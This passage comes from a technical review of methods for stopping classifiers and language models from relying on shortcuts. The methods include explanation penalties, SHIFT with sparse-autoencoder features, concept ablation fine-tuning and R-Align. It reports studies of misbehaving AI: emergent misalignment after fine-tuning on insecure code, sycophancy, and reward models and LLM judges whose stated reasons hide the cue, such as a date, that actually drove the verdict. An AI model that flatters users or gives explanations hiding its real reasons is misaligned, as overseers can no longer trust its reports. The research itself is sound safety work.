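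The outline of the clothing served as the expert's marks. The researchers trained a convolutional network (ResNet18) from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. For each objective they tried five strengths, with five random seeds each. The detailed results below are for ResNet18. The transformer had less room for improvement, but the main conclusions were the same.

Sufficiency raised accuracy on the shifted test set by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.6 for the explanation penalties, invariance and alignment. Both figures are best cases because the researchers chose the methods' strengths using that test set, although an appendix describes tuning on a validation set. The gains were largest when the shortcut was most reliable in training, and there was no notable gain on pictures without a shortcut. Accuracy on ordinary test data often fell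 as shifted accuracy rose, as expected when a classifier stops using a cue that is still useful there.

The uncertainty objective rarely helped. Combining all four objectives had worked best for Ying and colleagues, but here it did not reliably preserve the gains from sufficiency alone. The researchers chose each objective's strength separately before combining them, so better tuning might have helped.

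To measure reliance, they showed the classifier the clothing on a plain background, and then the shortcut without the clothing. They subtracted one accuracy from the other:

Φ = A_clothing − A_shortcut

A negative value means the classifier does better with the shortcut alone. The uncorrected network did better with the coloured square alone even when the square had matched the clothing in only half the training pictures. Sufficiency shifted reliance towards the clothing more consistently than any other single objective, especially for squares and highly predictive backgrounds. But this test favours sufficiency, which trains the network on pictures of clothing on a plain background, almost identical to those in the test. The rise in accuracy on the shifted test set is better evidence, because those pictures are complete.

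They measured plausibility mainly as the share of an explanation's total weight that falls on the clothing:

importance mass = Σ_(i in clothing) |ξ_i| / Σ_i |ξ_i|

where ξ_i is the importance of pixel i. Invariance and alignment raised this share by up to 14 points on average. The rise was clearest for three explanations based on gradients, and smaller and less consistent for three that alter the picture and observe the effect. The penalties had acted on gradients, so the improvement carried over mainly to closely related explanations. Even weak penalties shifted the explanations, and stronger ones added little.

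Dembinsky and colleagues interpret this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here the two are nearly the same quantity, because the invariance objective penalises the share of the gradient outside the clothing, which is one minus the gradient's importance mass. Before such training, a gradient concentrated on the clothing is some evidence that the classifier uses the clothing, but afterwards it mostly shows that training reduced the penalty.

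### Why colour casts are hard to correct

None of the objectives worked well against colour casts. Keeping only the clothing in a picture removes a square in the corner and most of a misleading background, but a colour cast also tints the clothing. The sufficiency objective therefore trains the network on pictures that still contain the shortcut.

Penalising the explanation has a similar weakness, because a mask cannot separate colour from shape, as in the earlier example of the coloured digits. A classifier that used only the colour of the clothing's pixels would still have a plausible heatmap. Pairs of pictures that differ only in colour address this problem more directly.

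### Why fidelity can fall as behaviour improves

To measure fidelity, Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels in steps, once starting with those the explanation ranked most important and once with the least important. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second. Their score is

DDS = Σ_i (L_i − M_i) ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Here n is the number of steps. M_i is 1 if the classifier still makes its original prediction after i steps of removing the most important pixels, and 0 otherwise. L_i is defined the same way for removing the least important pixels. The cubed factor gives early steps more weight.

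Fidelity sometimes fell even when the other measures improved. The invariance and alignment objectives raised it for some gradient explanations, but the sufficiency objective often lowered it. With the most predictive backgrounds, sufficiency improved accuracy under shift and reliance on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. With the most predictive squares, the four objectives together improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but fidelity still fell.

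The researchers suggest that, in the case of the squares, the correction shifted the explanation towards the clothing more than it shifted the classifier's behaviour. The corrected classifier still responded to the square to some extent, although its explanation now pointed mainly at the clothing. Before the correction, the explanation had pointed at the square, which accurately reflected the bad rule the classifier was using.

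The score could also fall because of how it is calculated. Suppose there are 20 steps, each removing 5% of the pixels, and both classifiers have explanations that rank the pixels perfectly. A classifier that uses only a small square changes its prediction at the first step and scores about 5.5. A corrected classifier that uses the whole item of clothing might keep its prediction until 20% of the pixels are gone and score about 2.9, because its evidence is spread over more pixels. A lower score is therefore a reason to examine a correction more closely, but it is not enough to show that the correction failed.

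### Chest X-rays

The mismatch between explanations and behaviour also appears in medical images. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2021), networks had to recognise enlarged hearts in X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection, while in the validation and test sets most came from the other. A second task, recognising pneumonia, used the same design, with the direction from which the X-ray was taken in place of the collection.

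For the heart task, the researchers used a circular mask that excluded the edges of the picture. For pneumonia, they had boxes around the signs of disease. They measured plausibility as the overlap between the mask and the pixels with the largest gradients, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
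| Shuffled pixels outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activation difference | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty of 2017 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The activation-difference method penalises a network if its internal features change when the pixels outside the mask are shuffled. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two labels' scores with respect to the pixels outside the mask.

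An AUC of 0.20 is far below the 0.50 expected from guessing, so the uncorrected pneumonia network was relying on the direction of the X-ray, which was now associated with the wrong answer. The activation-difference method raised the AUC to 0.68, although the overlap fell slightly. GradMask produced the best overlap, but its network did no better than guessing. AUC and overlap had risen together on simple drawings of crosses, but Viviano and colleagues found no such relationship on the X-rays and concluded that heatmaps are a doubtful way to diagnose why a network generalises poorly.

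The 2017 penalty did not help on either task, even though the researchers tuned it on validation data with the same reversed pattern as the test data. They note that some methods were much harder to tune than others, so a longer search might have found better settings.

The masks may also have been inadequate. The circular mask was based on a guess that the two collections differed near the edges of the images. If they also differ in the middle, a network can ignore the edges and still identify which collection an X-ray came from. The corrections also reduced performance when there was no shortcut to remove. With cases drawn equally from both collections, the activation-difference method lowered the average AUC for enlarged hearts from 0.93 to 0.63.

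### Everyday photographs

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) tested explanation penalties on two large collections of everyday photographs, using boxes drawn around the objects. Using boxes on 25 pictures, 1% of one training set, raised the share of the explanation inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, fell by 0.3 points.

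In their experiments, better explanations generally came with somewhat lower classification scores. This does not mean that the penalty failed, because the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so cues such as a person near a bicycle were still useful. Testing on these collections cannot show whether a penalty makes a classifier more reliable when such cues no longer help.

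Rao and colleagues tested this with bird photographs in which the background always matched the bird in training, as in the experiment with pairs described earlier. They again used boxes for only 1% of the training pictures. One of their networks was a B-cos network, designed so that each output can be broken down exactly into contributions from the pixels. Its accuracy on waterbirds against land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%.

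The paper calls these pictures the worst group, but the network did even worse on landbirds against water, where accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%. An ordinary ResNet-50 improved more evenly when the penalty acted on its last layer, from 53.7% to 60.7% on waterbirds against land and from 39.6% to 56.1% on landbirds against water. When the penalty used the same boxes but acted on the input pixels, accuracy on waterbirds against land fell from 53.7% to 47.9%.

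These gains are easier to trust than those from the clothing pictures or the X-rays, because Rao and colleagues removed the unusual combinations of bird and background from the validation set. The original validation set had the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the test set, so using it to choose settings would have leaked information about the test.

### Where penalties can work

The 2017 results are still good evidence that an explanation penalty can change a classifier's behaviour. On the digits with grey patches that gave away the label, the penalty restored accuracy on the shifted test set. Accuracy would not have recovered if the penalty had changed only the heatmap.

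The marks in that test were unusually good, since they covered the whole shortcut and none of the digit. The 2026 benchmark had equally exact marks for its coloured squares, but its invariance objective penalises the share of the gradient outside the clothing, whereas the 2017 penalty acts on the size of the gradient on marked features. If the gradients add up to 4 on the square and 1 on the clothing, 20% of the total is on the clothing. Raising the clothing's part to 16 brings the share to 80%. This lowers the benchmark's penalty but not the 2017 penalty, because the classifier is as sensitive to the square as before. The benchmark's small gains are therefore weaker evidence about the original method than they seem.

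Penalties may also work better when the marks reflect what produces the label. Talies and colleagues found that an uncorrected network tended to locate the tip of a crack from measurements along the crack, which often contain errors. They based their sensible targets on physics, fitting a standard formula for the stress around a crack tip to each measurement and training the network's heatmaps to resemble the result. They report that the network generalised better, as long as the penalty was not strong enough to spoil the predictions. Dembinsky and colleagues cite this work as a case where constraining explanations can be useful.

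In the experiment with the square in the corner, a network could move its heatmap towards a useless target and predict as well as before. A heatmap that resembles the stress field therefore still does not show that the network uses the stress field. Evidence that it does has to come from how well the network performs on new measurements.

### How to judge a claim that a classifier has been corrected

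1. Find out which data the developers used to set the penalty's strength. They can use training data, for example by matching the sizes of the penalty and the ordinary loss, as Ross and colleagues recommend. They can also use shifted data, as long as they keep a separate shifted test set for the final result and give the uncorrected classifier the same chance to benefit from the shifted data. If they chose the strength on the test set they report, the result is only a best case.

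2. Compare the corrected and uncorrected classifiers on shifted data, over several random seeds and separately for each combination of label and shortcut. An average can hide a group that did not improve. Some loss of accuracy on ordinary test data is acceptable if the shortcut was useful there.

3. Change the shortcut and see whether the predictions follow it. Deleting it is not enough, so the test should also include examples where it points to the wrong label. The altered pictures should not be of the same kind as those used for the correction.

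4. Repeat the training with random or deliberately wrong marks. If accuracy on shifted data improves just as much, the improvement did not come from the expert's knowledge.

5. Look at the explanations last, and include at least one method that played no part in training. Check its fidelity by removing the features it ranks highest. If a faithful explanation still highlights the shortcut, the classifier probably still uses it, however good the penalised explanation looks.

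## Language models: removing unwanted concepts inside the network

Some unwanted features of a text, like a colour cast in a picture, are not in any one place that an expert could mark. For example, many words can each give a small hint about a person's gender.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, measured how much information about gender remains in a text after its most obvious gender words are deleted. They used hundreds of thousands of online biographies, where the task is to predict each person's occupation. They deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", then trained new classifiers to guess gender from the remaining text. On data balanced by gender and occupation, where guessing gives 50%, a simple classifier based on the words present was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%. The best remaining clues included "women", "husband"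 and "mother". The network that predicted occupations also paid more attention to the word "women" after the deletion than before, probably as a substitute for the missing pronouns. So many words correlate with gender that deleting all of them is not feasible.

An agreeable tone is even harder to mark, because it may not depend on any particular words. So researchers have tried to find and remove such concepts inside the network.

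### Directions and internal features

At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called an activation, which is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in this space, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers can find a direction for gender by subtracting the average activation for texts about men from the average for texts about women, but they must already suspect that gender is a problem and have examples of both kinds of text.

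A sparse autoencoder finds directions without such examples. It is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum:

x = Σ_i f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

Each v_i is a fixed direction, or internal feature, and f_i(x) is its strength in this activation. The constant b is the same for every activation, and ε(x) is the error, the part of the activation that the sum does not capture. Training keeps this error small and penalises the total strength of the internal features, so only a few are active at once. People work out what an internal feature represents by reading the texts in which it is most active.

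### Trimming a classifier by hand

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used internal features to correct a classifier built on a language model. Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each internal feature contributes to the classifier's performance on the training data. The exact measure is the change in the loss when the feature is set to zero. Computing this separately for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimate it from gradients at ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero.
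2. Have a person inspect the most influential internal features and judge which are irrelevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still removed, to recover any accuracy lost in step 3.

A person judges a few dozen internal features instead of marking individual examples. Nobody has to know the shortcut in advance or collect labelled examples in which it fails.

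Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on biographies from *Bias in Bios*. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and found 67 influential internal features. They judged 55 of these irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.

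The table gives results on the balanced test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 internal features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
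| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The uncorrected classifier mostly classified by gender. After SHIFT and retraining, it did about as well as one trained on balanced data. Choosing internal features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with the help of gender labels. SHIFT could not have used individual neurons instead of these features, because almost none had a meaning a person could recognise.

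Retraining did not restore the reliance on gender, although gender still perfectly predicted the label in the training data. The retrained part was a linear classifier, and its input activations presumably no longer contained much information about gender that it could use.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their aim was to compare autoencoders, which they scored by the share of the possible improvement each one achieved:

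S = (A_after − A_before) / (A_balanced − A_before)

Here the A terms are accuracies before removal, after removal, and for a classifier trained directly on the intended label. On this measure, SHIFT without retraining scored about 0.86 in the original test. The automated version also worked on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, and on Amazon reviews, where the labels are the product category and the rating. However, the judge's agreement with hand-assigned labels was only 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it often missed internal features related to a concept.

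### Deleting the words instead

The biographies were an easy test, because removing features that can represent little more than single words gives most of the benefit. Ten of the 55 removed features come from the model's first stage, which represents individual words before the network combines them. Removing only these ten raises accuracy to 85.6%, with 72.3% in the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gives 84% accuracy, with 58.5% in the worst group.

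One can match SHIFT with retraining without using autoencoders. One can delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies of male professors and female nurses, then train an ordinary linear classifier on an early layer of the same language model. This classifier reaches 93.7% accuracy on the balanced test set and 89.2% in the worst group. Accuracy is only 86.5% with the later layer that Marks and colleagues used.

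Deleting gendered words such as pronouns can work even though gender remains detectable afterward. The remaining clues are weak, and professors and nurses describe very different work, so the profession is probably easier for a classifier to learn than the leftover signs of gender. Deletion could fail on a task where the intended feature is subtler.

Samuel Marks accepts the criticism. He distinguishes between whether a method works as intended and whether it beats simpler alternatives. SHIFT could have left enough information about gender for the classifier to use, and the experiment showed that it did not. But SHIFT did not beat deleting words, and Marks thinks researchers often pay too little attention to such comparisons.

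He is also wary of the obvious defence that SHIFT would still work on tasks where deleting words fails. SHIFT may have succeeded here only because removing those internal features amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case both methods would fail on the same tasks. He considers the existing evidence that SHIFT works more generally very weak, and suggests comparing the two methods on other tasks, perhaps the Amazon reviews. SHIFT does have the advantage that it can reveal a shortcut nobody has noticed, whereas a person has to know about a shortcut before they can delete its words.

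### Classifiers that behave identically

Marks proposed SHIFT as a first step towards solving a more general problem. Suppose two classifiers give the same output for every input in the available data, but only one reaches its outputs in the intended way, so they will differ on some inputs in later use. The problem is to identify that one without labelled examples from outside that data.

In the stricter version, the tester has no task inputs on which the two classifiers disagree. In the relaxed version, the tester has such inputs but not their correct labels. Ordinary testing fails in both versions, but the tester may examine the classifiers' activations and use unrelated text, such as the underlying language model's training data.

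Marks considers this important for supervising AI because developers often train AI systems to produce outputs that human evaluators approve of. A system that does what people want can earn the same approval as one that does whatever looks good to them. If evaluators cannot tell the outputs apart, they need evidence about how each system produces them. Marks studies classifiers because one can stipulate that two classifiers give exactly the same outputs, which is hard to do for systems that write text or take actions.

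In the biography experiment, the training data alone cannot show whether a classifier uses gender or profession. But 55 of the classifier's 67 influential internal features are irrelevant to profession, which is good evidence that it will generalise badly.

One objection is that the researchers interpreted the internal features using a large collection of general text, which surely mentions some male nurses and female professors and so may have supplied the examples that the problem is supposed to exclude. Marks expects that the training biographies would have been enough, because a feature that is active on female pronouns would still be recognisable, even if the researchers could not strictly rule out that it responds to them only when they refer to nurses. He concedes that this kind of ambiguity may be more serious for larger models and subtler behaviour.

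He also expects the method to fail on some of the cases that concern him most. For example, one classifier might judge whether a statement is true, and another whether intelligent people would believe it. The two agree on easy statements. Their internal features might represent "true" and "true according to experts", and a person who interprets features by reading the texts that activate them would struggle to tell these apart, for the same reason that the classifiers' outputs are hard to tell apart.

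Marks suggests two approaches. Researchers could interpret an internal feature by its role in the network's computation, including the other features it interacts with. They could also start with cases where the unwanted reasoning should be easy to recognise. For example, one classifier might predict whether a vault is secure, and another whether the vault's cameras will show it as secure. The second must always depend on a representation of the cameras, and that representation should be easier to find than the difference between truth and expert opinion.

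### Removing concepts during training

SHIFT corrects a classifier after training, and its chosen features must stay switched off whenever the classifier runs. Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, remove unwanted directions only during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a particular task. For a direction v of length 1, each activation z becomes

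z′ = z − ⟨z, v⟩v

where ⟨z, v⟩ is how far z extends along v. The operation also removes that direction from the gradients. Because the model cannot use the concept along v to lower its loss, training has to find another way to fit the data. Afterwards the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

The researchers look for unwanted directions in two ways. One is to fine-tune the model normally, subtract the original model's activations from the new ones, and use principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most. The other is to use a sparse autoencoder. In both cases, a person reads the texts that score highest (or lowest) on each direction and decides which directions to remove. The texts come from the training data or from the fine-tuned model's replies to general prompts, so the researchers don't need examples of the situation where the shortcut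 will fail.

They tested the method on two types of multiple-choice task in which a shortcut that worked in every training example was reversed in the test. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, but in training it could also rely on the gender usually associated with a profession. In the other, each prompt contained two questions on different topics, such as sport and grammar, and the model had to learn which one to answer. Ordinary fine-tuning failed on the pronoun task and on most of the question pairs. Removing the unwanted concepts raised accuracy from nearly 0% to nearly 100% in some cases, and autoencoder features worked better than principal components.

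The method failed on a pair that combined a question about subject–verb agreement with one about pronouns. The researchers could not find internal features that separated these closely related points of grammar. Removal can only be as precise as the directions used, so closely related concepts are a serious difficulty for the method.

Their other test was on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers removed directions that were active on text about crime, violence or secrecy. When these directions were principal components, harmful answers became 18 times rarer in one model and 6 times rarer in another, and both models still learned to write insecure code. The abstract of the version presented at ICML 2026 gives a tenfold reduction. The models were also less misaligned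 than models that had been trained on fewer examples and wrote equally insecure code, so the method did more than slow learning. Directions chosen by a person worked better than random or highest-ranked ones.

Casademunt and colleagues acknowledge that examples of good behaviour would probably work better where developers have them. Their method also does not make a model adopt the intended rule, because when one shortcut is blocked, the model may learn another that nobody thought to remove.

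A later comparison was less favourable to concept ablation fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that combined a desired trait, such as answering in French, with an undesired one, such as sycophancy or hate speech. On average over nine set-ups, the method gave a worse trade-off than the best alternatives between keeping the desired trait and suppressing the undesired one. The ranking is uncertain because confidence intervals were wide and results varied greatly between set-ups.

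Their own method does roughly the opposite of removing a concept. They train a small set of extra weights to produce the undesired trait, then freeze them and keep them attached while the model learns the task. Because the extra weights already supply the trait, training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn it, whereas removing a concept leaves that pressure in place. They discard the extra weights after training.

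### How a removed concept can return

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) illustrates this pressure with a company that trains a model on mathematics written in the style of a pirate but wants it to learn only the mathematics. Removing the pirate direction from the gradient will eventually fail, because the data still reward talking like a pirate and the model will learn a new way to express the concept. Casademunt and colleagues had already raised this possibility, calling a set of directions "leaky" if the model can get around its removal.

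An earlier experiment with small language models had a similar result. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, removed the half of each model's neurons most closely associated with place names, then retrained the model to recognise names in text. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034 and recovered to 0.915 after two epochs. The concept reappeared in earlier layers, often in neurons that had previously responded to similar concepts. The evidence is weaker for another model, DistilGPT2, where removing the same number of random neurons harmed performance more. The task also required recognising place names, so retraining rewarded relearning them.

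Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, followed a concept as it moved. Their method, also from Goodfire, applies the idea of the 2017 gradient penalty to an internal direction. In its simplest form, the penalty is the average over examples of

⟨∇s(z), v⟩²

Here s(z) is the score the network computes from activation z, and v is the direction of the unwanted concept. The penalty is large when the score changes a lot with the concept. The network can still represent the concept, as long as the score does not depend on the concept.

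They tested the penalty on DINOv2, an image model, using bird photographs in which the background always matched the bird in training. They found the background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both land and water. When they kept penalising the original direction, accuracy on the worst group rose, but the network began to represent the background along a different direction that the penalty did not cover. They therefore recalculated the direction during training, and doing so every 50 steps raised accuracy on the worst group from about 85% to 95%. In their main experiment, the various forms of the penalty reached 93% to 97.7% when applied at the last layer, compared with 51.6% without correction.

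A concept can also remain in a form that no single direction captures. Suppose two numbers in an activation are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for water backgrounds, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for land backgrounds. Both numbers average zero for each background, so no linear detector can separate land from water. But their product is always 1 for water and −1 for land, and a later layer can approximate that product.

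LEACE removes a concept by making the average activations with and without it equal. When Fel and colleagues applied it at a middle layer of the network, a newly trained linear detector could barely find the background at that layer, with an AUC of 0.59. But a nonlinear detector still had an AUC above 0.98, and linear detectors worked again within two layers. A linear test at the layer where a concept was removed is therefore not enough to show that the concept is gone.

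Quintin's *Alignment Papers Roundup* suggests a test of how easily a network can evade an explanation method. Researchers would penalise reliance on every feature that could help with the task until the explanations showed almost no reliance on any of them. If the network still classified well, it must be using information that the explanations missed. The proposal concerns explanations of inputs, but it should also work for internal directions.

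### Concepts that nobody can find in the data

Fel and colleagues also used their penalty against sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. They studied OLMo 3, an open language model that becomes more sycophantic during a stage of training on pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. They measured sycophancy by asking the model factual questions, telling it that its answers were wrong, and recording how often it changed them.

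An expert would have found little to mark in this training data. A language model classified fewer than 1% of the examples as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected answers than preferred ones. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. The sycophancy probably arises because a large model wrote most of the preferred answers and a much less sycophantic small model wrote the rejected ones. Training may then reinforce a difference between the two models that no single answer shows.

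The researchers then penalised the model's reliance on a sycophancy direction when it compared the two answers. Sycophancy stayed close to its level before this training stage, while the model kept most of the improvement on other benchmarks. The approach also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The penalty that worked multiplied the gradient along the direction by the activation's position along it, but several other forms of the penalty failed.

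In another experiment, they had a language model choose the concepts to penalise, much as Karvonen and colleagues had done with SHIFT. The task was to recognise a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and every patient with the condition in the training data also had a chest drain, a tube used to treat it. Claude Opus 5.5 looked for internal features that were not evidence of the condition, and found drains, electrode leads and text at the edges of the images. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.3% without correction and 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Some of the penalised classifiers matched or exceeded 56.0%, but each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes its accuracy by four percentage points.

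### Training on stated reasons

A language model can also give its reasons in words, which are much easier to read than internal features. Generative reward models, for example, are language models that compare two answers, explain which is better, and give a verdict. Developers use these verdicts as rewards to train another model.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a reward model's verdict spuriously correct if it picks the right answer for the wrong stated reason. In their example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model prefers the better, sympathetic answer because it contains a bulleted list. To measure how common this is, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each comparison, drawing on human reviews where these existed. Gemini then checked whether the reward model's explanation contained the reference's main reasons.

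On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the reward models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were almost equally accurate, at 74.7% and 74.1%, but 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were spurious, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. When Lai and colleagues used each to train the same smaller model, the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the copy trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose.

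Their method, R-Align, trains the reward model by reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and another language model judges that the explanation matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they also trained reward models on the verdict alone. The last column of the table shows the average benchmark score of a model trained with each reward model. Before this training, that model scored 53.9.

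| Reward model | Correct verdicts | Spurious share of correct verdicts | Score of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdict only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

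Training the larger reward model on verdicts alone made correct verdicts more common, but more of them were spurious. R-Align reduced the share of correct verdicts that were spurious for both model sizes. The models trained with its verdicts had the highest average scores, though not the highest score on every benchmark.

The spurious share compares a stated reason with the reason in a reference explanation, so it measures plausibility, not fidelity. A reward model could choose an answer because of its bulleted list, then cite its sympathy in the explanation, and R-Align would still reward it in full. Most of the reference explanations also come from a language model, and a reward model may give a good reason that the reference omits.

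The scores in the last column are better evidence that R-Align changed more than the wording. If the trained model's reward depended only on the verdicts, as it presumably did, better explanations could have helped it only if the verdicts also improved. The scores do not show that the stated reasons produced the verdicts. Testing that requires changing a suspected cue and checking whether the verdict changes.

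Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six language models, all since superseded. They added a label to each of two answers, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and asked each model to compare the answers and explain its choice. Then they swapped the labels and asked again. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date, and never mentioned the date in its explanations. On creative writing, the difference for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points, and it never mentioned the date either. Two models mentioned the date in about half of their explanations on factual questions, but their choices still shifted by more than 30 points.

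A date can be a legitimate reason to doubt a factual answer, but it is hardly a reason to prefer one story to another. In either case, an explanation that mentions only accuracy or style can match a reference perfectly even when the verdict depended on the date.

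## Training several accurate classifiers that use different features

The corrections described so far work only if someone can recognise the unwanted feature, which is sometimes impossible. For example, a doctor may find several blood tests equally plausible as predictors of death. For such cases, Ross and colleagues proposed find-another-explanation, which trains a series of classifiers and penalises each one for using the features that earlier ones relied on most. A domain expert can then choose among them.

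### Find-another-explanation

The procedure uses the same gradient penalty as before, but a program fills in the annotation mask:

1. Train a classifier with an empty mask.
2. Compute its input gradient for every training example. In each example, mark the features whose derivatives are at least a fraction c of the largest one, ignoring signs.
3. Add these marks to the mask, keeping the marks from earlier rounds.
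4. Train a new classifier with the penalty on the enlarged mask, then go back to step 2.
5. Stop when accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

If θ_t stands for the weights of the classifier from round t, and M_c for the marking in step 2, the mask grows as

A_0 = 0, A_(t+1) = A_t ∪ M_c[input gradients of θ_t]

Ross and colleagues often set c to 0.67, which marked 2–5% of the gradient components. They suggest that the number of accurate classifiers found before stopping roughly measures how redundant the data are.

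In the earlier linear example, the intended feature was x₁ = y, the spurious feature was x₂ = 2y, and ordinary training ended at the weights (1, 2). The derivative for x₁ is therefore half as large as the derivative for x₂, which is below the 0.67 cutoff, so the method marks only the spurious feature. With a strong penalty on x₂, the next classifier's weights come close to (5, 0), which uses the intended feature alone. The expert can now compare two classifiers, even though nobody had suspected x₂.

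In the third round, the mask covers both features. With λ₁ = 1,000, the weights shrink to about (0.027, 0.053), and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of about 0.53. It would still favour the correct label in data without noise, but with noise, or in the limit of a very strong penalty, its accuracy drops to chance. The weights have the same ratio as in the first round because the penalty no longer favours one feature over the other.

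The method fails if both features have the same scale. With x₂ = y, ordinary training gives the weights (2.5, 2.5), and the method marks both features at once, so it never finds (5, 0) or (0, 5). If x₂ = sy with s > 1, the weights have the ratio 1 to s, so with c = 0.67 the method finds the alternative only if s is above about 1.5. Changing a feature's units can therefore change whether the expert sees one classifier or two.

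### What the 2017 experiments found

On the artificial images of coloured squares, the second classifier switched from the corner rule to the top-row rule without any human annotations. The third had noisy gradients and was no more accurate than guessing. Ross and colleagues had to raise λ₁ from a thousand to a million to get this result, and they warn that its accuracy may be misleading because such a large penalty can outweigh the labels.

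On Decoy MNIST, one round of automatic marking restored accuracy on the shifted test set to the level reached on digits without patches. In later rounds, the gradients spread more evenly along the strokes of the digits, but by the last round the classifier had started to use the grey patches again in some cases. This may be because, as the linear example suggests, the mask by then covered so much of the digit that training no longer favoured the digit over the patch.

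On the combined flower and tumour measurements, later classifiers relied less on the flower features than the first one did. They had lower training accuracy but were more accurate on the test set without the flower features, so a developer who chose by training accuracy would have kept the first classifier.

The results were least convincing on the discussion posts about atheism and Christianity. The most influential words changed from round to round and mostly remained sensible, and training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable. A later classifier can therefore rely on plausible words and still be less accurate on test data than the first.

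Ross and colleagues wrote that, given enough models that are right for different reasons, "hopefully at least one is right for the right reasons". They did not claim that the procedure always finds the intended rule.

### Making the gradients perpendicular

Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, point out that find-another-explanation stops after one round if the first classifier already responds to every feature. Their alternative, local independence training, trains M classifiers at the same time and penalises every pair whose gradients point in similar directions. It minimises the average over the training examples of

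Σ_m L(θ_m) + λ Σ_(a<b) cos²(∇f_a(x), ∇f_b(x))

Here L is the cross-entropy of one classifier, f_a(x) is the log-odds that classifier a computes for input x, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two gradients. The squared cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Perpendicular gradients are a sensible goal because they mean that knowing how one classifier responds to a small random change in the input does not help to predict how the other responds. A small change δ changes the output of classifier a by about δ · ∇f_a and that of classifier b by about δ · ∇f_b. If δ is random, with the same variance in every direction, the correlation between these two quantities is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular.

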